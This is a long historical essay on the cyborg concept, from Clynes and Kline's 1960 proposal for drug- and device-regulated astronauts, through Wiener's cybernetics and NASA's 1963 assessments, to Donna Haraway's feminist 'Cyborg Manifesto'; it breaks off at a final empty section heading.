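# The cyborg from Clynes and Kline's 1960 space-medicine paper to Donna Haraway's feminist manifesto

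## What Clynes and Kline meant by "cyborg" in 1960

"Cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", means a living body joined to technical devices. The engineer Manfred Clynes and the psychiatrist Nathan Kline coined the word in 1960 for a human being adapted by drugs and implanted devices to live in space. In 1985 Donna Haraway, an American historian of science and feminist theorist, adopted it for a hybrid of machine and organism, both real and fictional, which she used as an image for feminist politics. Clynes and Kline's meaning was narrower than most later ones. It depends on cybernetics, feedback and homeostasis, three ideas unrelated to space travel.

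Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in the 1940s after the Greek word for a steersman (Billman 2020). Its central idea is feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next one. A thermostat, for example, compares a thermometer's reading of a room with the chosen temperature and turns on the heating or cooling if the two differ. The changed temperature becomes the next reading. In *Homeostasis*, the physiologist Billman divides such a loop into the variable under control, a sensor, a comparator that finds the gap between the reading and a set point, and an effector that acts to close the gap. A machine that uses feedback to steer itself towards a set goal is called a servomechanism.

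Living bodies contain loops of the same kind. In homeostasis, the body keeps internal conditions such as temperature and blood pressure stable without conscious effort. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the term, choosing the Greek for "similar" over the Greek for "same" because the conditions vary within a range. When blood pressure rises, receptors in the large arteries fire faster, a cluster of nerve cells in the brainstem processes the signal, and the nerves slow the heart and let the blood vessels widen until the pressure falls. The set point can also move. During exercise, for example, the body holds its blood pressure higher than at rest. Clynes and Kline proposed to shift such settings deliberately, with devices from outside the body, to suit environments in which humans had not evolved.

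### An engineer and a psychiatrist at Rockland State

Clynes and Kline both worked at Rockland State Hospital, a large mental hospital in Orangeburg, New York. Clynes was born in Vienna, studied engineering and music in Melbourne, took a master's degree at the Juilliard School in New York and performed as a concert pianist. He became the hospital's chief research scientist in 1956 and ran its Dynamic Simulation Lab, where he applied the mathematics of control systems to the body. In 1960 he also invented the Computer of Average Transients. According to a profile of him in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, this machine averaged repeated recordings of the brain's electrical activity so that a recurring response stood out from the noise.

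Nathan Kline, who had directed research at Rockland since 1952, specialised in drugs for mental illness. He organised a large study of reserpine, a tranquillising drug from the Rauwolfia plant, on the hospital's wards. According to the Lasker Foundation's *Noce, Robert*, the citation for a medical prize that Kline shared in 1957, psychiatrists linked the large-scale use of reserpine more closely with him than with any other investigator. He then turned to severe depression, which the new tranquillisers did little to relieve. According to the Lasker Foundation's *Kline, Nathan*, he reported in 1957 that iproniazid, an early antidepressant, had made long-hospitalised patients more alert and sociable within five weeks, and he won a second prize for this work in 1964. The 1960 cyborg needed both Kline's knowledge of which chemicals might alter the body or mood and Clynes's ability to design control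 loops.

### The fish that carries its own water

Clynes and Kline set out the idea in *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), which appeared in the September issue of *Astronautics* and drew on a paper they had given that May at an Air Force symposium. They started from the fact that homeostasis suits an organism to one environment. Humans, hibernating animals and cold-blooded fish, for example, handle temperature differently, each in a way that works well in its own setting. In the past, evolution adapted organisms to new environments by altering their bodies over generations. Clynes and Kline thought that biochemical, physiological and electronic changes could now do some of this within a single lifetime, without altering heredity. They wrote that space travel invited man "to take an active part in his own biological evolution".

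Clynes and Kline considered it dangerous to rely on a sealed cabin of air to keep an unmodified body alive on long voyages, which they expected would eventually last several thousand years. They saw such a cabin as only a stopgap, and compared its passenger to a fish that takes a little water along in order to live on land, warning that "the bubble all too easily bursts." They suggested that a clever fish with a good laboratory and training in biochemistry, engineering and cybernetics would instead design an instrument that let it breathe air.

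The comparison shows how much a cabin's passenger depends on its walls, but not that an implant would fail less often than a wall. The clever fish would die if its instrument broke. Hester (2023), in *Space Agency*, a study of the cyborg's beginnings in American astronautics, likewise argues that moving life support inside the astronaut's body shifts his dependence to other things without ending it. Clynes and Kline claimed less than their fable suggests, since they spoke of "partial adaptation" and still wanted a ship or station for the most extreme temperatures.

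Another of Clynes and Kline's arguments concerned attention more than safety. An astronaut who must keep checking and adjusting equipment just to stay alive, while also flying his vehicle, "becomes a slave to the machine". They proposed making the adjustments as automatic as a heartbeat.

### The definition and the control loop

Clynes and Kline gave the name "cyborg" to an "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously". "Exogenously extended" means that some components come from outside the organism, such as a pump, a sensor or a supply of a drug. "Organizational complex" means that the cyborg is the body and the devices together. "Homeostatic" restricts the devices to regulating internal conditions, and "unconsciously" means that they do this without the wearer's attention, as the body's own controls do. Clynes and Kline added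 that the purpose of the cyborg is to adapt the organism to new environments.

The name "cybernetic organism" fits the definition a little loosely, because every organism regulates itself by feedback and so is already cybernetic. The historian Ronald Kline pointed this out in a passage that Hester quotes. His more exact expansion of "cyborg" is "cybernetically extended organism".

Blood pressure supplied the worked example. A sensor reads the systolic pressure, the peak that each heartbeat produces. A comparator sets the reading against a reference value chosen for the conditions in space. The difference between the two then controls the release of a drug: an adrenergic one, which acts like adrenaline and raises the pressure, or a vasodilator, which widens the vessels and lowers it. Clynes and Kline gave no figures, so the following ones are invented, as is the simple rule that the dose is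 proportional to the gap:

dose = 0.1 × (reference − reading)

Suppose the reference is 120 millimetres of mercury, and a positive result gives the dose of the adrenergic drug in units per hour, while a negative one gives the dose of the vasodilator. At a reading of 100, the loop gives 2 units per hour of the adrenergic drug. When the pressure climbs to 112, the dose drops to 0.8. When it overshoots to 126, the loop switches to 0.6 units per hour of the vasodilator. The corrections shrink as the pressure settles. If physiologists then found that 100 was the better pressure in weightlessness, the same hardware could hold the body there with only a change of reference. At a reading of 112, the loop would now give the vasodilator instead of the adrenergic drug.

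Clynes and Kline acknowledged that someone would first have to know the best blood pressure for each condition in space, and in 1960 no human had yet been there. A second difficulty was that the body would still be regulating its own blood pressure. If the brainstem kept returning the pressure to 120 while the device was set to 100, each would counteract the other. Clynes and Kline listed altering the body's own reference values, inside or outside the brain, among further possibilities, but they did not explain how to do it.

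### The pump and the rat

One component already existed. The Rose osmotic pump is an implantable capsule, driven by osmotic pressure, that releases a drug slowly. Keraliya, Patel and colleagues (2012), in *Osmotic Drug Delivery System as a Part of Modified Release Dosage Form*, trace it to the Australian scientists Rose and Nelson, who developed it in 1955 to deliver drugs to the gut of sheep and cattle. It has a chamber of water, a chamber of salt and a chamber of drug. Water passes through a membrane into the salt, the salt chamber swells, and a latex diaphragm pushes the drug out on the other side. The rate of release follows from the construction:

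release rate = (A × θ × Δπ × C) / l

Here A is the membrane's area, θ its permeability, l its thickness, and Δπ the difference in osmotic pressure across it. C is the concentration of the drug. The rate stays constant as long as some salt remains undissolved.

By 1960 such capsules could deliver as little as 0.01 ml a day for 200 days. Experimenters had used them in rabbits and rats, and to give people a continuous supply of the anticlotting drug heparin. An early model, 7 cm long and weighing 15 g, was implanted under the skin of rats weighing 150 to 250 g, so it was 6 to 10 per cent of their body weight. Clynes and Kline printed a photograph of a 220 g rat with a pump in place and called the animal "one of the first Cyborgs" in the caption.

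The rat in the photograph met only part of the definition. Its pump came from outside and needed no attention, but the formula for the release rate has no term for the animal's state. The capsule was only the effector of a control loop. With no sensor or comparator, it would have kept dosing at the same rate whether the rat was well or ill. Clynes and Kline stated that a continuous control loop required the pump in combination with "sensing and controlling mechanisms".

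### From wakefulness pills to life without lungs

Clynes and Kline's proposals for the astronaut address problems ranging from weightlessness to magnetic fields, and some depart much further from ordinary medicine than others. For flights of a few weeks or months, they wanted the crew awake and alert almost continuously. Stimulant drugs, which they called "psychic energizers", would cut sleep to a few hours a day at most. They said this was already a reality and that efficiency tended to rise in tests of it, but they gave no data.

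For flights of a year or more, Clynes and Kline suggested lowering an astronaut's body temperature to slow his metabolism, since he would have little reason to be awake if the ship ran well. Doctors might cool him from outside, cool his blood as it passed through a shunt between an artery and a vein, or induce hibernation through the pituitary gland. An astronaut consumes about 10 lb a day (2 lb of oxygen, 4 lb of fluid and 4 lb of food), or 3,650 lb a year, but Clynes and Kline did not estimate how much of that a slower metabolism would save.

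Clynes and Kline proposed replacing the lungs with an "inverse fuel cell" so that astronauts would not need to breathe. The device would run on solar or nuclear energy, splitting the carbon dioxide that the body produces, removing the carbon and recirculating the oxygen. Astronauts could switch back to ordinary breathing wherever there was air. A shunt would also recycle fluid by carrying urine, once purified, from the ureters back into the veins.

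Clynes and Kline proposed a radiation detector coupled to a Rose pump that would inject protective drugs as the radiation level rose. This differs from the blood-pressure loop because the drugs don't change the radiation that the detector measures. Billman calls such an arrangement feedforward, meaning that the system responds to a disturbance before it has altered the body, like a furnace that starts when someone opens a window. The system can act early, but it can't detect whether the dose was right.

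In 1960, researchers had the pump, drugs that acted on the heart and the mind, and some animal work, including experiments at the Air Force School of Aviation Medicine in which a combination of two compounds raised monkeys' resistance to radiation. Clynes and Kline said the closed blood-pressure loop was already possible, given the right drugs and reference values, but they reported no working example. The artificial lung and the hibernating crew were speculation, and Clynes and Kline conceded that some of their solutions "must resemble science fiction". A study commissioned by NASA found in 1963 that the technology of the day could not replace the heart, lungs or kidneys, according to the Space.com article *Cyborg Astronaut Space Race Heats Up*.

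### Neither robot, prosthesis nor pilot

Unlike a cyborg, a robot contains no organism. Clynes and Kline used the word only for the "robot-like problems" of staying alive, which they wanted to relieve the astronaut of. A prosthesis usually restores a lost function so that its wearer can live in the ordinary environment, whereas their devices were meant for healthy people in an environment where no unaided body can survive. An artificial hand also needs its wearer's attention each time it grips something. The journalist Ashley Dunn, in a New York Times column that Carder-Russell (1997) reposted in *MEDIA*, considered the cyborg new because it joined machine to human below the level of conscious action, which virtually all earlier tools had required.

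The pilot at the controls is the easiest to confuse with the cyborg because he too forms a single system with a machine, but he operates it by reading instruments and making decisions. Billman uses the airliner to illustrate levels of control in the body. The autopilot corresponds to the automatic reflexes, and the human pilot corresponds to the higher centres that can override them. In this comparison, Clynes and Kline's devices correspond to the autopilot.

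Clynes later loosened the definition. According to Dunn, he was willing to call a person on a bicycle a cyborg. Tricycle gives cyclists and typists as examples of the kind of partnership he had been thinking of all along. The 1960 text does not support that recollection, because a bicycle extends a rider's legs but leaves the rider's body to regulate its own blood pressure and temperature.

### Who triggers the pump

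This automatic regulation was meant to leave man "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel", but Clynes and Kline's remarks on psychosis are hard to reconcile with that aim. They saw a strong possibility that an astronaut on a long voyage would have a psychotic episode, and they admitted that no servomechanism could yet fully handle one. His kit might include an emergency osmotic pump containing a phenothiazine, a powerful antipsychotic, and reserpine, the drug from Kline's ward study. But people in such an episode often deny that anything is wrong, so he might refuse the medicine. Clynes and Kline therefore proposed that, where monitoring was adequate, someone on Earth or a companion on board should be able to trigger the pump.

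The loop now includes other people. Instruments monitor the astronaut, a doctor or crewmate judges his behaviour against an idea of sanity, and a device inside his body carries out the decision. Clynes and Kline also considered reducing his control over himself elsewhere in the paper. They expected hypnosis to be useful in space, noted that much remained to be learned about the "abdication of executive control", and mentioned a preparation in development at Rockland that might make people easier to hypnotise. Hester concludes that the cyborg is at least as much a test subject as a test pilot.

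Clynes and Kline let an astronaut in unbearable pain choose to become unconscious, but they took the decision about treatment away from an astronaut with psychosis. This is reasonable in a plain emergency, because a deluded astronaut is a danger to himself and his crew, and a drug that ends the delusion gives him back the freedom he had lost. But Clynes and Kline did not specify who on Earth would make the diagnosis, on what signs, or what the astronaut could do if it was wrong.

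## The cyborg in Cold War cybernetics and military research

Clynes and Kline first presented the cyborg in May 1960, at a symposium sponsored by the US Air Force. Some of the ideas behind it came from wartime gunnery, and military doctors were its first audience, but Clynes and Kline wanted to keep space travellers alive and proposed no weapon. Haraway later called cyborgs the offspring of militarism, which is only partly right for the cyborg of 1960.

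### Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, with German bombers attacking Britain, Norbert Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Wiener spent the next few years on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian of science Peter Galison explains that a shell took up to 20 seconds to reach an aircraft, so a gunner who aimed at the plane's current position was sure to miss.

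Aiming ahead of a moving aircraft was hard. Suppose a bomber flies at 100 metres per second, covering 2 kilometres in 20 seconds. Its pilot weaves smoothly, swinging 50 metres to either side of his course and completing each weave in 40 seconds. As he crosses the centre line, he is moving sideways at almost 8 metres per second. A straight-line forecast made then would put him 157 metres to one side after 20 seconds, when he would actually be back on the line.

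Wiener wanted a machine that would learn how a plane weaved in flight. Radar followed the plane, and a primitive computer described its movements over the previous tens of seconds statistically and used this description to predict its position 20 seconds later. The machine started afresh with each plane because Wiener found that data from one pilot was a poor guide to how another would fly.

Wiener knew nothing of what went on in the cockpit, so he treated the pilot and the plane together as one servomechanism. If the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, the calculation was the same whether the cause was a design fault, a clumsy pilot or the wind. Engineers in the wartime radar programme used the term "black box" for a component that they knew only by its inputs and outputs.

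The predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, so it was useless for a gun that needed predictions 20 seconds ahead. It probably failed beyond that range because a pilot's recent movements limit what he can do in the next second or two but leave him free to do something new after that. The officials who saw the machine still found its short predictions uncanny, and Wiener believed that it had reproduced a human intention. Such short predictions were weak evidence for that belief. In the example above, a straight-line forecast two seconds ahead is wrong by only about 25 centimetres, so a machine could predict slow manoeuvres well without capturing anything of the pilot's intention.

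### From the enemy pilot to everyone else

Wiener then applied the same analysis to his own side. A gunner takes time to move the controls after deciding to turn the gun, and the gun takes time to respond. Wiener combined these delays with the flight of the shell, treating the gunner too as part of a servomechanism. Galison observes that ally and enemy came to resemble each other in this way of thinking.

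In 1943 Wiener and his colleagues extended the idea to purpose in general. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed towards a goal. A torpedo that steers itself after a boat meets this definition, with or without a person inside. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition excluded nothing. He argued that a clock that broke down at midnight on New Year's Eve would count as purposeful, and so would a brick that fell on a passer-by. Wiener and a colleague accepted that even a roulette wheel with a hidden weight was purposeful, but they distinguished such passive objects from active ones like guided missiles. By then, according to Galison, Wiener had turned a wartime convenience into a general claim that human intention was no different from a machine's self-regulation.

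Clynes and Kline needed only two things from cybernetics, the theory of feedback and the practice of describing a person and a device as a single system. Wiener's predictor had to anticipate the pilot's decisions, whereas the 1960 cyborg's devices were supposed to leave the astronaut's decisions to him. Clynes and Kline's other main idea, homeostasis, came from Cannon's physiology, which predated the predictor.

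Soviet engineers stayed closer to Wiener's treatment of the pilot. Hester, drawing on the historian Slava Gerovitch, reports that they called the cosmonaut a "living link" in a human-machine system and analysed him in the same terms as its other links. Their spacecraft were fully automatic, and the manual controls had very limited use. Before Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, some scientists feared that weightlessness and isolation might derange him, and planners were reluctant to let him override the automatic controls. Clynes and Kline had the same fear about long voyages, but they proposed a drug pump that someone else could trigger.

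The cyborg seems to have been marginal to cybernetics itself. Galison's account of the field after the war includes John von Neumann's work on computers, the anthropology of Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, and physiologists' models of the heart and of nerve disorders. None of this work involved building devices into a living body. The space-medicine community was more receptive. Hester quotes the historian Ronald Kline, who published "Where Are the Cyborgs in Cybernetics?" in 2009, as writing that this community took Clynes and Kline's ideas seriously even though they seemed radical.

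### The Air Force symposium

Space medicine in the United States was largely a military field. Nautilus' *The Dark History of Space Medicine* dates the world's first Department of Space Medicine to 1949, at the Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine in Texas. The same school sponsored the symposium in San Antonio where Clynes and Kline gave their paper, "Drugs, Space and Cybernetics".

Columbia University Press published the full version in the symposium's proceedings in 1961, with Kline's name first and "Evolution to Cyborgs" added to the title. It was at least 26 pages long, compared with five in *Astronautics*, and discussed drugs in more detail. According to Hester, Kline and Clynes named amphetamines among their stimulants and considered an anaesthetic related to cocaine for the disorientation that weightlessness causes.

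*Astronautics* printed the shorter article alongside weapons news. Near the article's closing pages, the magazine ran a photograph of a Snark missile releasing a dummy nuclear payload and a notice that the Army was transferring seven missile systems from one of its agencies to another. These items suggest who read about the cyborg, but not who funded the work. Clynes and Kline worked at a mental hospital and acknowledged no military grant in the article. The Air Force is known only to have given them a place to present their proposal and provided some of the research they cited.

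The Air Force was more directly involved in the related idea of bionics. De Rossi and Pieroni (2013), in *Grand Challenges in Bionics*, write that Major J. E. Steele coined the word in 1958 with reference to a research programme at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Steele meant systems that copy functions of living things. Unlike a cyborg, a bionic machine in his sense need not contain any living part.

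### NASA's two assessments of 1963

NASA, a civilian agency, commissioned an eight-month study of the cyborg. Orwell Today's *Cyborg Man*, a repost of a text of uncertain origin, names the Hamilton Standard Division of United Aircraft as the contractor. The final report, *Engineering Man for Space*, appeared in 1963 under Driscoll's name.

Driscoll's subject was broader than the 1960 cyborg. Hester quotes him as examining people's capabilities and limits in space flight, and the "theoretical possibility" of making artificial organs, drugs and lowered body temperature part of a spacecraft's life support. He considered drugs for anxiety, depression, fatigue and motion sickness, and for slowing the metabolism. He found that artificial organs were not yet feasible, which ruled out the most radical part of Clynes and Kline's programme, since the heart, lungs and kidneys were the organs space travel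 strained most. Drugs and cooling were less demanding because they left the astronaut's own organs in place.

Driscoll also wanted the astronaut to be "in the control loop as the forcing function". In control engineering, a forcing function is an outside input that drives a system, so the phrase puts the astronaut in command. Yet according to *Cyborg Astronaut Space Race Heats Up*, the study also covered master control over the astronaut's brain and body. Driscoll's astronaut therefore both gave commands and was controlled, like the astronaut in the 1960 paper.

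NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center produced a more hopeful assessment in July 1963. In *The Human Parameter in Space Flight*, Sharpe (1963) reviewed what was known about keeping people alive in space. He began by calling the astronaut the one component of a crewed spacecraft that engineers could not redesign, but referred readers to an appendix for "an interesting theoretical exception", the cyborg. Sharpe wrote there that its realisation "may be closer than is at first apparent."

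Sharpe's evidence was mostly about replacement parts. The Cleveland Clinic had built two models of an artificial heart and tested them in dogs. Soviet researchers had replaced nerves in dogs with fine platinum and tantalum wires, and a patient had written his name on a blackboard with an artificial hand controlled by electrical signals from his muscles. These were advances, but a heart being tested in dogs was far from one that a healthy astronaut could rely on for years, and the artificial hand was only a prosthesis. The three works he cited to support his optimism included an essay by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and a chapter on extraterrestrial intelligence.

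Sharpe gave about five pages of his review to the cyborg and the rest to the approach that Clynes and Kline had wanted to replace, which took the body as fixed and measured what it could stand. He adopted the concept of the "functional borders of space", the altitudes at which one vital function after another fails, from the Air Force space-medicine specialist Hubertus Strughold. At about 10 miles the lungs can take up no oxygen, even when a person breathes pure oxygen at the surrounding pressure, and at about 12 miles the body's fluids begin to boil. Engineers could use such limits to work out what a cabin or a suit had to supply.

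If Orwell Today's text is reliable, Strughold was among the critics who thought the cyborg both unworkable and repugnant. The same text attributes a milder view to Michael Del Duca of NASA, who saw the cyborg as only one way to exploit cybernetics and imagined people using sunlight directly, as plants do.

NASA did not build cyborgs. Vice says that the agency supported cyborg research for nearly a decade and that federal interest had faded by the late 1960s, when dialysis machines were still as big as refrigerators. The only NASA project it cites as evidence is the 1963 study, so "nearly a decade" may be an overstatement. By 2010, according to *Cyborg Astronaut Space Race Heats Up*, NASA was relying on drugs, exercise, better spacesuits and radiation shielding, partly because it wanted to bring its astronauts home and a body altered for space might not do well on Earth. Clynes and Kline allowed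 for a return to ordinary breathing but said little about how an astronaut would reverse his other adaptations.

### Survival in space and the Cold War

In their 1960 article, which does not discuss warfare, Clynes and Kline cited the Air Force's radiation experiments on monkeys because they wanted drugs that would protect astronauts. Such drugs would also have an obvious use for soldiers in a nuclear war. Hester cites a much later example of this overlap, a grant of 20 million dollars from the US Department of Defense for research on a genetic alteration that might protect radiation patients, soldiers and eventually astronauts.

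The Cold War's influence is clearest in how Clynes and Kline defended their proposals. Near the end of the paper, they conceded that some might seem fanciful, but replied that Soviet scientists were working in many of the same areas, including breathing extra oxygen before a launch, altering the organ of balance with drugs and surgery, and cooling the body to help it withstand low pressure. Soviet interest made the ideas more respectable but was not evidence that they would work. The same rivalry had helped space medicine as a whole. Sharpe quotes the physiologist Fred Hitchcock as saying that the field became respectable on 4 October 1957, the day the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1.

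Hester points out that the CIA was investigating LSD and hypnosis for psychological torture in the same period that Clynes and Kline hoped to use hypnosis and mind-altering drugs in space. She presents this as a shared interest of the time and gives no evidence that the CIA used or funded their work. The military did share a practical problem with Clynes and Kline, which was the effect of flight on the body. NASA drew its first astronauts from military pilots, and the Air Force already had doctors who studied that effect.

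### The popular cyborg

The New York Times reported on the San Antonio symposium months before *Astronautics* printed the article, and *Life* magazine followed on 11 July 1960 with a painting by Fred Freeman of a cyborg unreeling an electric cable on a distant planet. The hobby website Cyberneticzoo shows the painting on its page *1960*, with a caption from a later book. According to the caption, electrodes would control the cyborg's heartbeat, temperature and breathing, and others in the pleasure centres of his brain would help him through the tedium of the journey. Clynes kept a large photograph of the painting on his wall for years.

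Writers soon began using "cyborg" outside space medicine. SF Encyclopedia's *Cyborgs* lists early fictional uses in the comic *Space Man* (1962) and Frank Herbert's novel *The Eyes of Heisenberg* (1966). Popular science books also spread the word, including D. S. Halacy's *Cyborg: Evolution of the Superman* (1965), which Wikipedia mentions, and David Rorvik's *As Man Becomes Machine* (1971). Rorvik wrote of a "new era of participant evolution", echoing Clynes and Kline.

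Martin Caidin's novel *Cyborg* (1972) gave the cyborg a military role, which it had lacked in 1960. Its hero, the test pilot Steve Austin, loses both legs, an arm and an eye in a crash. Surgeons replace them with artificial parts that make him stronger and faster, and he becomes a government agent. Television adapted the book as *The Six Million Dollar Man* and later added *The Bionic Woman*, which helped spread Steele's word "bionics". Austin controls his artificial limbs consciously, so the 1960 definition would class them as prostheses rather than as parts of a cyborg.

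Frederik Pohl's novel *Man Plus* (1976) kept more of the original idea. A government project rebuilds the astronaut Roger Torraway to live on Mars, replacing his lungs with a device and his muscles with motors. The surgeons also castrate him without his knowledge or consent, and the project employs a woman who resembles his wife to pose as his nurse and keep him manageable. Clynes and Kline had been ready to give people on the ground power over the astronaut, and Pohl built his plot on that power. In the film *The Terminator* (1984), the cyborg was an armed machine with living tissue over a metal skeleton rather than an altered human.

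## How Haraway made the cyborg a feminist political myth

Donna Haraway was already working on a very different cyborg when *The Terminator* came out in 1984. She had trained as a biologist. In *You Are Cyborg*, a profile for Wired, Kunzru (1997) describes her as a doctoral student at Yale in the late 1960s, in a department deeply involved in protest against the use of herbicides in the Vietnam War. Biology interested her less as laboratory research than as part of politics, religion and culture. By the late 1970s she was teaching the history of science at Johns Hopkins University and writing about the scientists who study apes. In 1980 she moved to the University of California, Santa Cruz, to teach feminist theory.

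### A commission from Socialist Review

In 1983, Socialist Review, an American left-wing journal, asked several socialist feminists to write about the future of their movement under President Ronald Reagan. Socialist feminists hold that capitalism and male dominance support each other and that women have to fight both. The journal asked Haraway for a few pages, according to The Brooklyn Rail's *Manifestly Haraway* (2017). Her essay, *A Manifesto for Cyborgs* (Haraway, 1985), was more than 40 pages long.

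In *The Haraway Reader* (2004), which reprints the 1985 essay, Haraway recalls that a West German socialist journal had also asked her about reproductive technology at the time. An earlier version of her material on genetic engineering appeared in German in 1984, under a title that means "Better a cyborg than a goddess". Socialist Review's Berkeley collective wanted to print the finished essay, but its East Coast collective opposed printing it on political grounds.

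The Yale Review's *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise* places the writing of the manifesto late in Reagan's first term. The American left was in retreat, welfare programmes were shrinking, and the government was planning a system, called Star Wars by its critics, to defend against nuclear missiles. Haraway wrote with nuclear war in mind, and she thought many of her allies were responding wrongly to high technology.

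Kafer (2013), in *Feminist, Queer, Crip*, writes that Haraway opposed two feminist positions, the rejection of science and technology and the search for a single theory covering all women. Both could rest on the idea that women are closer to nature than men are. If women share such a nature, technology looks like a male assault on it, and every woman has the same reason to resist. Kunzru explains that this idea is dangerous because people tend to treat whatever they call natural as unchangeable, and women had heard for generations that they were naturally weak, submissive and incapable of abstract thought.

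Haraway ended the essay by declaring that she "would rather be a cyborg than a goddess". The goddess stood for a spiritual feminism that looked to Mother Earth for women's freedom. In the same sentence, Haraway conceded that cyborg and goddess were partners in the spiral dance, a ritual that anti-nuclear protesters had performed in a California jail. She disagreed with the spiritual feminists but expected to be arrested alongside them.

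Many readers know the essay as *A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 1991), the revised version in her book *Simians, Cyborgs, and Women*. Its subtitle has "the Late Twentieth Century" instead of "the 1980s". Most of the changes are slight, such as the loss of a phrase about "a different unconscious", but one about gender is more important. In 1985 Haraway wrote that gender might not be a global identity after all. The later wording, which Kafer quotes, adds that it still has "profound historical breadth and depth". Another text in circulation, also called *A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 1985), has the later title and the original date, although its notes describe a protest in 1987 and cite a book from 1993.

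### From hybrids to alliances

Haraway claimed that by the late twentieth century everyone was a cyborg, a hybrid of machine and organism. She included people without implants, because people worked, reproduced and received medical care in close combination with machines, and biologists had begun to describe organisms as systems for processing information. In conversation with Kunzru, she gave the everyday examples of athletic shoes designed for a single activity and gyms built around the idea of the body as a high-performance machine. Kunzru writes that, by her standard, all 9,978 residents of the nearby town of Healdsburg were cyborgs.

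Almost none of Haraway's cyborgs would meet the 1960 definition, since a running shoe, for example, does not regulate anything inside the body. Her argument from biology is also weaker than her argument from work and medicine, because describing the immune system as a communications network does not put a machine into it. Haraway partly allowed for this by writing that people find themselves to be cyborgs "insofar as" they know themselves through such sciences and through their daily practices.

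Haraway next argued that three boundaries had weakened. She held that, after research on evolution and animal behaviour, no trait convincingly separated humans from animals, including language, tool use and social life. The boundary between organism and machine had blurred because machines now seemed able to move and develop by themselves. "Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert," she wrote.

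Haraway treated the boundary between the physical and the non-physical as part of the one between organism and machine. She thought it had become vague because microelectronic devices were tiny and worked by invisible signals. This worried her. Trucks were carrying small cruise missiles around Europe, and she thought the women protesting against them at Greenham Common in England understood such weapons better than the men in trade unions whose members needed defence jobs. She wrote that the new machines, though they seemed weightless, caused "immense human pain in Detroit and Singapore".

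A boundary can matter even when it is hard to draw. Chimpanzees use tools, for example, but they still differ from people. Haraway's political argument, however, needed only the weaker conclusion that nobody could settle what women are or should do by pointing to a fixed line between nature and artifice.

Haraway tempered this optimism by arguing that the same technologies brought new forms of power, which she called the "informatics of domination". She set out the change in a chart of more than 30 pairs, each matching an older term with its replacement. Reproduction gives way to replication, hygiene to stress management, and mind to artificial intelligence. The pairs reflect a habit of treating everything as a problem of coding. Once engineers or managers can express bodies, jobs and weapons in a common code, they can take apart, recombine and exchange them.

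Haraway tied this to women's working lives through the "homework economy", a term she took from her colleague Richard Gordon. It included work done at home, such as assembling electronics, but mainly meant that many kinds of jobs were taking on conditions long typical of women's jobs. Employers could treat workers as a reserve labor force, break up their tasks and ignore the limits of the working day. Men were losing secure union jobs, while electronics companies preferred to hire women in poorer countries. She also cited an estimate that women produced about half of the world's subsistence food, yet gained little from high-technology agriculture. She wrote that new technologies made the homework economy possible but did not cause it.

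Haraway thought feminists had looked for unity in the wrong place. Socialist feminists based it on labour, which they extended to include housework and motherhood. The radical feminist Catharine MacKinnon based it on men's sexual appropriation of women. Haraway objected that each theory treated one kind of oppression as basic and added the others by analogy, and that white feminists of both schools had kept an "embarrassed silence" about race.

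Her alternative came largely from the theorist Chela Sandoval, who had studied how "women of color" became a political name in the United States. A Black woman often found that "women" meant white women and "Black people" meant Black men. No shared essence defined the women both categories left out, so they had to build their alliance deliberately. Haraway called this kind of bond affinity, related "not by blood but by choice". Her favourite example was the Livermore Action Group, which campaigned against a nuclear weapons laboratory in California and brought together witches, engineers, Christians, mothers and Leninists. In a later note she described her own affinity group, the Surrogate Others, at the 1987 protest at the nuclear test site in Nevada. Its members emerged from a large artificial desert worm in solidarity with the animals that had to burrow in the same ground as the bombs.

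The cyborg adds to the case for affinity a picture of a self that was never whole or pure, and so has no lost natural unity to restore. But the case does not depend on the claim that everyone is a cyborg. Sandoval's example would count against a single female identity even if computers did not exist. Nor does being a hybrid make anyone an ally, because on Haraway's definition the officer who directs the missiles is as much a cyborg as the woman protesting at the fence.

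### What "ironic" and "myth" mean

Haraway introduced the essay as an attempt to build "an ironic political myth". A political myth is a story or image offered to shape how a movement understands itself, so it isn't judged as true or false the way a factual claim is. She was competing with myths she considered already powerful. She saw the Garden of Eden, Marxism and psychoanalysis as sharing a plot in which an original unity breaks up and people long to restore it. She thought feminists who wanted to return to nature were repeating that plot. Her cyborg, by contrast, begins as a mixture and "would not recognize the Garden of Eden".

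Although Haraway called the cyborg a myth, parts of her essay can be checked. Whether electronics firms preferred to hire women is a factual question, and so is whether a trait separates humans from animals. The myth is how she told people to see themselves in light of such facts.

Haraway used "irony" to mean holding incompatible things together because both are true, without expecting to resolve them. From one point of view, a cyborg world imposes a final grid of control on the planet and ends in a Star Wars apocalypse. From another, people might live without fear of their kinship with animals and machines. Haraway wanted feminists to see from both points of view at once. She compared this stance to blasphemy, which takes a faith seriously and stays inside it. She meant to stay inside socialism and feminism in the same way while mocking their pieties.

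Haraway drew much of her material for the myth from feminist science fiction. In Vonda McIntyre's novel *Superluminal*, Laenea becomes a pilot by accepting a heart implant and other alterations that let her survive travel faster than light. She is the figure in the essay closest to Clynes and Kline's astronaut. Another character, a diver whose altered genes let her talk with killer whales, also wants to become a pilot, but the implants would endanger her bond with the whales and the other divers. Clynes and Kline treated adaptation as a technical problem and did not ask which relationships it might damage.

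Haraway closes with the image of a salamander, which can regrow a lost leg. The new limb may be double or misshapen but still work. She wanted this kind of regeneration for people whom history had injured. The salamander recovers without returning to its old form, whereas Clynes and Kline's 1960 devices were meant to hold a body at a chosen setting.

Some readers missed the irony. In the interview, from about 2000, Haraway says people took passages of "barely restrained fury" for enthusiasm about technology. She concludes that irony is a dangerous strategy because it assumes readers share the writer's experience. She also regrets the phrase "post-gender", which she applied to the cyborg's world in 1985. She accepts it only in the sense that the present system of gender is not necessary. She adds that she had thought of the cyborg as female, partly to take over male territory.

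### The unfaithful offspring

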